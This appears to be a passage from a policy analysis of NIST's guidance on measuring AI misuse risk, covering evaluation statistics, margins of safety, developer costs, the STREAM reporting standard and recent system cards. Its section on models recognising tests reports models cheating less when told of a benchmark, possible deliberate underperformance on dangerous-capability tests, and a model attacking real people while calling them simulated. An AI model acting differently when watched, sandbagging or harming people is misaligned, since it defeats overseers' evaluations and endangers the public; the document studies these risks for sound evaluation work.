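Finally, the methods are immature. In January 2025, NIST said that few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards were adequate in real conditions. This had not improved much by late 2026. In September, Osborne and Barez's *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026) called for better tools for measuring AI safety. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reported that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

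Some of these problems could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. But extra effort by attackers and improvements after release both raise the real risk above the measured risk, so a developer should not expect the errors to cancel out.

### What 30 failures can show

If a model fails the same task in all 30 of the evaluators' trials, its true success rate may still be above zero. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average would fail all 30 about 21% of the time.

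A better way to report the result is to give an upper bound. The usual 95% bound is the success rate, *p*, at which 30 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The true success rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 9.5%. If it were, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have this chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.095)²⁰ = 0.86

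More runs lower the bound, but slowly:

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of success within 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

The 86% is a cautious upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, not a forecast. If the developer had thought every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test, Bayes' rule would give a 39% chance after the 30 failures. The chance would be lower if the model had also failed much easier tasks. But the 30 failures alone are not enough to conclude that the model is incapable.

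The calculation also accounts only for chance, and assumes that the attacker uses the same prompts and tools as the evaluators. Suppose the model succeeds 1% of the time with the evaluators' set-up, but 5% of the time with one that users build three months after release. The evaluators have a 74% chance of seeing no success in 30 runs, while an attacker with the better set-up has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. Running the evaluators' set-up 1,000 times would have given a more precise estimate of the 1% success rate, but would not have revealed the 5% rate.

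The runs must also be independent. If all 30 failed because somebody forgot to install a program, they provide little more evidence than one run would.

### Using several methods

NIST's main remedy for unreliable results is to measure the same capability in several ways, varying the type of test, the grading and the model's tools. When the results conflict, NIST advises developers to try to avoid *false negatives*, which means wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. NIST gives this advice in its chemical and biological appendix because misuse in those areas could cause so much harm.

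Caution has drawbacks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer uses three tests whose errors are independent. Each test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 20% of the time.

| Rule for calling the model dangerous | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 20% |
| At least two of the three tests say so | 10.4% | 10.4% |
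| Any of the three tests says so | 0.8% | 48.8% |

The most cautious rule misses hardly any dangerous models but flags nearly half of the harmless ones. That tradeoff may be reasonable if the threat is a pandemic and a flag only leads to further testing, but it would be a poor one if every flag meant cancelling a useful product, or if the harm were a slight rise in spam.

Running three tests helps much less if they share the same weaknesses. If all three use the same badly written prompt, they may all miss the same dangerous model, and the developer could be little better off than with one test. A written benchmark, an expert's conversation with the model and a practical trial are more likely to fail for different reasons than three written benchmarks.

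NIST also suggests that developers publish where their results conflict, how many runs they did and what settings they used. Otherwise, a developer that ran five tests could report only the three most reassuring ones.

### Checking tests against real use

NIST recommends checking tests against the actual misuse of proxy models, which matters because tests can agree with one another and still fail to reflect real-world misuse. If two earlier models scored 40% and 60% on a fraud test, and the second led to far more fraud, a new model's score of 80% is worrying. If both models led to about the same amount of fraud, the test may be measuring something that does not matter much to criminals.

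This check works best for common kinds of misuse, such as fraud and ordinary cybercrime. It provides almost no evidence about whether a model could help with a biological attack, because few people have the motive to attempt one and a model might be able to help for years before anybody tried.

Developers also can count only the misuse they detect. Suppose a company finds 100 cases of misuse of one model and 80 of the next, but its monitoring catches half of all cases for the first model and only a quarter for the second. Actual misuse has risen from 200 cases to 320. People running a downloaded model on their own computers may leave the developer no records. NIST has since published a report on monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues.

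When enough proxy models are in use but nobody knows how people misuse them, NIST suggests further tests on harmful or dual-use tasks in a realistic setting. It also suggests releasing models in ways that produce real-world evidence with little risk. For instance, giving a model to a few hundred vetted security professionals would show how much they could improve it before criminals had the chance.

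### Accuracy on one benchmark and beyond it

A narrower statistical problem is how far a benchmark score applies to questions outside the benchmark. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), which came out in February 2026, deals with this. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that evaluators often confuse:

- **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark.
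- **Generalized accuracy** is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in it.

For misuse, generalized accuracy is nearly always the more useful of the two, because an attacker will not ask the benchmark's exact questions. It is also more uncertain, since the questions are only a sample. If *n* is the number of questions and *k* the number of times the model answers each, the uncertainty (as a variance) is roughly:

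benchmark accuracy: W ÷ (n × k)

generalized accuracy: B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)

*W* measures how inconsistent the model is when it answers the same question repeatedly, and *B* measures how much its success rate differs between questions. Repeating the questions reduces only the uncertainty from that inconsistency. Evaluators need more questions to reduce the rest.

Here are three invented models that each average 60% on 100 questions. The table shows the 95% margin of error in percentage points:

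| Model | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets the same 60 right | 0 | 0 | ±9.6 | ±9.6 |
| Somewhat consistent | ±5.5 | ±1.8 | ±9.6 | ±8.0 |
| Has a 60% chance on every question | ±9.6 | ±3.0 | ±9.6 | ±3.0 |

After ten runs, the developer knows the somewhat consistent model's score on the benchmark to within 1.8 points, but its accuracy on similar questions only to within eight points. A report that gave the smaller figure without explanation would mislead readers.

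Evaluators commonly estimate uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this gives a valid range for generalized accuracy but too wide a range for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also warn that some common methods give invalid estimates of uncertainty or depend on assumptions evaluators have not noticed.

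NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which affects comparisons with a proxy model. Suppose model A always gets 65 of 100 questions right and model B always gets 60, so A is certainly better on this benchmark. They disagree on only 15 questions, of which A gets ten right and B gets five. If the models were equally good in general, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time. The developer of model B therefore has little reason to claim that B is less capable, let alone safer.

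AI 800-3 also proposes a more elaborate method, the *generalized linear mixed model*, which statisticians already use in other fields. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and together they determine the chance, *p*, of a correct answer:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The method estimates abilities and difficulties from the answers. It requires more assumptions than taking an average, although evaluators can check some of them. When the assumptions are sound, it can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely than an average can.

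Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 leading language models and three popular benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST says that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on a person's opinion of which test is "easier", as with Irregular's cyber challenges.

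The method can also separate models' inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. When given the same question repeatedly, the models were less consistent on the arguments than on the tables, where they did much better on some questions than on others. An attacker who could recognise a right answer would therefore probably gain more from retrying tasks like judging the arguments.

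These methods make benchmark results more trustworthy, but they cannot show that a benchmark measures misuse risk, because the "similar questions" are still the same kind of questions as those in the benchmark.

### Two versions of the margin of safety

Because some uncertainty will always remain, NIST suggests in both drafts of the guidance leaving a *margin of safety*, which should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. In the first draft, this margin lies between the estimated risk and the most risk the organisation is willing to accept (its risk tolerance), but in the second it lies between the estimated risk and the real-world risk.

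The first version works like a weight limit on a bridge, which engineers set well below the load they estimate the bridge can bear. The second version is harder to apply because nobody knows the real risk before release. A developer also can't "leave" a gap between its estimate and the real risk, since the real risk doesn't depend on the estimate.

NIST's wording is slightly inconsistent. The glossary refers to the "actual level of risk", which makes the margin impossible to check in advance. Practice 5.3 refers to "anticipated real-world risk", which a developer can at least estimate by adjusting its measurements for what they probably missed.

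Suppose a developer estimates from its tests that a model would raise the yearly probability of some attack by 0.4 percentage points. It thinks that users' improvements could double this, and that undiscovered ways round the safeguards could raise it by half again:

0.4 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.2 percentage points

The margin, as the second draft defines it, is the difference between 1.2 and 0.4, or 0.8 points. This correction is useful, but the developer still has to decide whether 1.2 is too much. If its tolerance is one point, it should not release the model as planned. Under the first draft, the same developer would have seen a margin of 0.6 points between 0.4 and its tolerance, which might have looked comfortable. The second draft's correction shows that the margin should have been at least 0.8 points.

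The two versions therefore work best together, with the second used to correct the estimate and the first to decide how to respond to it. This is difficult under the second draft because it lacks the first draft's explicit risk thresholds. NIST still tells developers to consider their risk tolerance and suggests documenting why a release falls within it. But a developer could see the figure of 1.2 first and then decide that its tolerance had been 1.5.

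The old thresholds were not very strict either. NIST told developers to weigh benefits against risks when setting them, and to keep refining them as circumstances changed, such as when expected benefits grew. A company could have raised a threshold just before a profitable launch. But NIST also suggested documenting the thresholds, so anyone who saw successive versions of the documentation could have noticed the change and questioned it.

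The first draft also applied thresholds before release. If the risk of model theft was above an organisation's threshold, NIST advised the organisation to adjust or halt development until the risk came down. The second draft still advises adjusting or halting development, but only until the risk is "adequately managed", which is more open to interpretation.

A threshold of one percentage point of added risk is of little use to a company that cannot tell whether a model adds 0.1 or two. The company could instead set limits on test results, as Anthropic did with the uplift ratios in its planning trials, and decide in advance which safeguards each result would require. These limits are cruder, but others can check whether the company kept to them. In the final version of the guidance, NIST should recommend such limits wherever developers cannot estimate the risk itself.

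Developers also need to decide how large the correction should be, and their own records are a good place to start. Suppose a company's last four models succeeded at a test task 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 4 times as often six months after release as they did before it, because users had found better methods. The company might multiply its next result by the average, 2.2, if the potential harm is minor, but it should use at least 4 if the harm is severe, because the average would have been too low for one of the four models.

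### When a model recognises the test

All these remedies depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would in real use. That is becoming less safe to assume, and the guidance does not discuss the problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

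A model may suspect that it is being tested without being sure, and neither suspicion nor certainty proves that it acted differently. Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test influenced a model's choices by looking for signs of this inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

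There is some early evidence that the effect can be large. For another LessWrong post, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
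| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated much less often when told about the benchmark, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. It also concerns cheating rather than helping somebody with a cyberattack.

Something similar could still distort a test of safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 90% when it does not. It suspects a test in 96% of the evaluators' conversations but in only 5% of real ones:

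In testing: 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4% of harmful requests answered

In real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6% answered

The model would answer harmful requests about seven times as often in real use as in testing. The refusal rates and the 5% are invented, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. But a developer could not rule it out if it tested only under conditions that the model could recognise as a test. A capability test would have a similar problem if a model deliberately did worse when it suspected it was being tested for dangerous abilities.

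A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it look worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. They recommend against dismissing this behaviour as an artefact of the test, partly because the model often attacked even when, asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Evaluators should therefore take bad behaviour seriously even if the model thought it was in a simulation, and give less weight to good behaviour when the model suspected a test.

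More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but realism can conflict with safety. In the cyber test that went wrong, AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI afterwards paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The new controls were necessary, but a model without normal internet access has fewer of an attacker's tools and may have another clue that it is being tested.

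An easier precaution is to run the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. If the results are similar, recognizing the test probably matters little for that task, although the results could also be similar because the model suspected a test even without those signs. If the results differ a lot, the developer should rely on the more worrying one and allow a larger margin of safety.

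## Can developers carry out these measurements?

Measuring a dangerous capability in several ways, with enough runs and realistic conditions, takes money, time and specialists. After NIST published the first draft of the guidance in July 2024, critics questioned whether developers could do this. Most of their comments date from that September, so NIST had a chance to answer them in the second draft.

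### Practices without a known method

The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 companies, objected that no technical guidance or formal standards yet existed for achieving the first draft's objectives. It asked NIST to supply technical guidance for every practice or, where none existed, to call the practice "aspirational" and indicate what guidance might follow. SIIA was concerned partly because lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, as in Colorado, and a regulator might one day require a practice that nobody knew how to carry out.

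The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, similarly complained that NIST's first draft listed seven unsolved challenges and then made recommendations as if the solutions existed. The group wanted NIST to recommend research into the missing methods instead.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at GovAI, pointed out that the first draft of NIST's guidance told developers to estimate risk but not how. They wanted suggestions on whether estimates should be numerical, who should make them and how to combine them. They also advised against using these estimates to decide whether to release a model, because the estimates were unreliable. They preferred limits on measured capabilities, which developers can check more reliably.

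NIST's reply in the second draft was the footnote admitting that some objectives may be out of reach. NIST also added the three appendices on measurement, which answer part of the GovAI researchers' complaint with appendix E's arithmetic and appendix D's advice on combining expert opinion. More technical guidance has appeared since, but it is uneven:

| What NIST recommends | Technical guidance by December 2026 |
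|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | NIST's draft AI 800-2 and the International Network's step-by-step guide |
| Statistical analysis of benchmark scores | NIST's AI 800-3 |
| Uplift studies | A NIST draft, open for comment until February 2027 |
| Making up for a red team's lack of time | Suggestions in the guidance, but no way to calculate how much help is enough |
| Allowing for users' improvements after release | No method in the guidance |
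| Choosing the size of a margin of safety | A general rule that it should grow with severity and uncertainty |

The footnote only partly answers SIIA, because it does not identify which objectives developers may be unable to achieve. A regulator could also copy a practice into law without the footnote.

Still, the label "aspirational" would have been too crude. A developer can red-team a filter even if nobody knows how to convert the team's 160 hours into an attacker's 1,500, and a company might have used the label as an excuse to skip red-teaming altogether. Labels would also go out of date, as NIST's remark about the shortage of simulated networks did. For each recommendation, NIST could instead say whether a tested method exists, date that judgement, and suggest what developers can do until there is one.

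The AI Alliance's alternative has a bigger problem because companies will keep releasing models while the research continues, and a rough measurement with stated limits is more useful to them than none.

### Scarce experts and secret information

Even when a method exists, a developer may not be able to use it. NIST acknowledges in the second draft that developers may lack access to the expertise they need, and that information about some risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, may be closely guarded.

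The shortage seems to affect even rich companies. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, says that the company based its conclusion about chemical and biological risk mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Small numbers matter because each expert will miss things. Suppose that each has a 40% chance of noticing a particular dangerous ability, and that their judgements are independent:

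Three experts all miss it: 0.6³ = 22%

Ten experts all miss it: 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%

Experts with the same training would tend to miss the same things, so the real benefit of adding seven more would be smaller.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement" in its comment, but asked NIST to recommend that developers make more use of independent experts in writing threat profiles, designing capability tests and red-teaming. It accepted that some threat information is too sensitive to share with outsiders.

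CDT's request is reasonable, but it would increase demand for specialists who are already scarce. Shared tests would help, because one group of specialists can serve several companies. Versions of SecureBio's virology test, for example, appear in safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a flaw in a shared test affects everyone who relies on it.

NIST relies on government agencies for threat information, since they can study sensitive risks in classified settings and help share what they learn. But NIST names no agency, channel or deadline, and voluntary guidance for developers cannot require an intelligence service to brief anyone. A large US company that already gives the government early access to its models can probably get some help, but a small company, or a foreign one that publishes its model weights, may get none.

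NIST therefore assigns the job sensibly but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Agencies would reach more developers if they wrote and updated a set of unclassified threat profiles. Each profile could specify an actor's skill, money and time without revealing what a government knows about particular groups. The AI Alliance made a similar request when it suggested that NIST identify the risk areas developers should focus on.

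### Cost for small and open-weight developers

The cost of testing depends heavily on the method. Once AISI had built its hardest cyber range, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost only about $2,000. Active Site's laboratory trial offered 153 people up to 39 sessions of four hours each:

153 × 39 × 4 = 23,868 hours

Paying participants a hypothetical $20 an hour would cost about $477,000 at full attendance, not counting staff, equipment or materials. A leading AI company can afford that for an important model, but a university group probably can't.

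The AI Alliance argued that smaller companies could not afford to comply with many different frameworks, not that the tests themselves were too expensive. For open models, its main complaint was that the first draft expected developers to monitor how people used a model and to be able to withdraw it. Mozilla (2024) also wanted guidance that suited the wider AI ecosystem and not just a few companies with closed models.

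Developers can test a model before release even if they cannot monitor its use or withdraw it afterward. The AI Alliance accepted that developers of open models can identify the most significant misuse risks, and it wanted NIST to recommend that they red-team their models. Schuett and colleagues went further and recommended more extensive risk assessments before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model. Their case is stronger for such models, because a developer cannot take back published weights if it later discovers a problem.

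To address cost, NIST says developers may apply the practices differently depending on their "size and resources". This helps a small company with a weak model, but size is a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. A company with 30 employees could release a model that is very good at finding software flaws. NIST also says that measures should be proportionate to a model's risks, but does not explain what a developer with a small budget and a high-risk model should do.

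Schuett and colleagues proposed a clearer rule. Developers of less capable models could use lighter versions of the practices, such as fewer and less detailed threat profiles, while developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to do more. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, but the threshold would at least give developers a number to check. This matters because they estimated that companies and researchers had already released at least 180 models of the size the definition covers.

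NIST's better suggestion for small developers is to compare their model with a proxy model, since most of them build models weaker than the leading ones. But this works only if someone else has tested the proxy properly and published enough detail for a fair comparison.

Published scores can easily mislead a developer who uses them this way. In its report on o3, OpenAI said that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one right answer per question. SecureBio later used a harder version in which the model had to find every right answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. A small company relying on OpenAI's report would have thought the two models were equally capable at virology.

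### The social setting of harm

CDT also commented on the first draft, together with the research institute Data & Society. They argued that technical tests alone cannot show how people will misuse a model or whom they will hurt. They wanted developers to consult social scientists, public health specialists and the groups most likely to be victims.

One of their concerns is that a test may measure the wrong thing. For example, researchers might measure deception by how well a model bluffs at poker, but that is weak evidence of whether a fraudster could use the model to win a lonely person's trust over several weeks.

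A red team may also miss risks outside its expertise. CDT and Data & Society warned that a team made up only of experts in complex cyberattacks might neglect simple phishing. EPIC, a privacy organisation, commented on the first draft that bias in a model can itself produce false test results. For instance, if a model's safeguards work better in English than in Spanish, an English-speaking red team will overestimate them.

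CDT and Data & Society also thought that numbers based on proxy tasks could give "a false sense of precision". They recommended adding expert judgement, scenarios and consultation. They also recommended asking outsiders to interpret ambiguous results, because a company's own staff may feel pressure to read them as reassuring.

In its second draft, NIST accepts the objection in principle and tells developers to use methods that take account of "both technical and societal factors". Its advice on attackers' motives, expert input and diverse red teams fits this aim, but it gives little detail on how to measure societal factors. Appendix C mostly describes tasks for a model, or for a person using one, and does not explain how to study victims or criminal markets. In 2025, CDT was still asking NIST to say explicitly that "experts" includes social scientists.

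The objection matters most for fraud and for sexual images made without consent, where the harm depends heavily on how offenders choose victims and spread material. It matters less when the question is whether a model can break into a network, because social research can't answer that. The extra work may also be manageable. Offenders' habits probably change more slowly than AI models do, so a developer could use the same social research for several releases.

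Better records of real misuse would supply some of the missing social evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), which address the second draft, propose a new practice of checking how well developers detect and respond to misuse. Developers would study the cases they caught, those they missed at first, and why safeguards failed.

A developer could begin by testing its monitoring system with simulated misuse. Suppose testers make 200 attempts and the system detects 150, or 75%. If it also detects 90 real cases in the same month, the true number is about 120 (90 ÷ 0.75). This estimate is probably low because real offenders may hide better than testers. It also leaves out misuse of downloaded models.

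### The STREAM reporting standard

Outsiders can judge a developer's tests only if the developer describes them properly. NIST's suggested documentation is brief and leaves much to the developer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a much more detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

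STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which threat the test is about, and what score would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent.
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, who or what marks the answers, and how reliable the marking is.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, prompts and tools.
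- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to consider the results, and whether anybody disagreed.

A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. On the criterion about scores, for example, a developer meets the minimum by saying whether a result would be strong evidence either way. To earn the full point, it must give the score ranges, justify them, and say whether it chose them before running the test. Not all the criteria apply to every test, since some are alternatives. If 20 apply and a report fully satisfies six and meets only the minimum for five, it scores 6 + (5 × 0.5) = 8.5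 out of 20.

All the information must be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

STREAM handles secrecy better than the guidance does. NIST allows developers to keep sensitive documentation private, but then the public cannot tell whether it exists. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out dangerous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the published report.

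The first version of the standard does not cover red-teaming or uplift studies. It grades only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a similar system for AI benchmarks in general, warns that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous test.

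Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard came out. They chose reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Two analysts assessed most of the benchmarks separately, and all three authors discussed the disagreements. The companies could then object.

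The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported benchmark for Opus 4 reached 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 5 of 19. Together, the companies at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria when each criterion is judged by its best example in any of the reports. They could therefore have improved their reports considerably just by following one another's examples.

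The gaps also matter for NIST's own documentation list:

| What NIST suggests documenting | What the three reports lacked |
|---|---|
| Tasks, results and a representative sample of the data | An example question from any benchmark |
| A method that somebody else could repeat | Full details of elicitation |
| How the results relate to misuse risk, with uncertainties | A concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion |

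The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic described one as 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult. With so few questions, a score of 60% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, because their virology score came from a harder version of the test, with several right answers, than the one Gemini took.

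Developers could easily supply most of the missing items. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also recommends giving one example question, with hazardous details removed if necessary. Elicitation methods are harder to disclose, because the details might help attackers or competitors. Poor reporting of test set-ups is also common outside misuse testing. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, which collects results from many kinds of AI benchmarks, finds that 78% leave out at least one detail of the test set-up.

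### Recent system cards

Developers now publish much longer reports, usually called system cards. Three from 2026 show which parts of NIST's lists the public can see for chemical and biological risk:

| Model | Reported | Missing or unclear | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Expert red-teaming, two uplift trials, and automated tests sorted by threat | A results section for chemical tests | Anthropic, with PhD-level biologists as trial participants |
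| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Expert and non-expert red-teaming, and automated tests | How many experts took part, and whether elicitation was good enough in one test | Anthropic, with no outside check of its conclusion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | The two pandemic experts' instructions and findings, a laboratory simulation, and predictions of unpublished results | A threshold for a worrying result in the simulation | OpenAI and outside scientists, with a separate report by SecureBio |

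The Mythos Preview card comes close to listing tests by threat profile, as NIST suggests. Anthropic also reported how many people took part in the uplift trials, their expertise and the time they had, which are details NIST suggests recording for red teams. According to its contents page, the card has about nine pages on biological tests and their results, but only about one on chemical risk.

The Mythos 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Even so, the LessWrong reviewers could not tell whether Anthropic had got the model's best performance on one of the automated tests. They were also highly concerned that Anthropic had not asked outsiders to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities or to verify its claims.

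Outside testing would have been most useful on chemical and biological weapons. In its earlier card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to make new kinds of these weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. The card's summary cites METR's outside tests to support its conclusion that the model was well below human engineers at AI research, but cites no outside test for the much more doubtful conclusion about chemical and biological weapons.

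When a card does mention an outside organisation, readers should check what it did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a system card whose cyber tests included 23 private challenges developed with Irregular and simulated networks developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Outside help with design can make a test more realistic, but the developer may still run it and interpret the results alone. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio's of GPT-6.2 Astra offer more independent evidence because those organisations published their own findings.

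Cards can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated log in its card for GPT-6 Astra. In September, the company recorded that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. A log like this helps anyone using the model as a proxy tell which version of a test produced a score.

A complete record would also say how long the developer had to interpret its results, as STREAM recommends. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI says that, based on internal tests over a few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra before release. NIST recommends treating unresolved doubt as a reason for caution when biological results conflict.

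None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic follows the guidance. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, seven months before NIST's first draft, and Anthropic arranges its tests around its own Responsible Scaling Policy. NIST also drew on companies' existing work, including OpenAI's 100-person planning study, which may explain some of the resemblance. A gap in a public card doesn't prove that a company ignored NIST's advice either, since the company may have kept the documentation private. Better evidence would be a company's statement that it uses the guidance, or a record that it changed a test because of the guidance.
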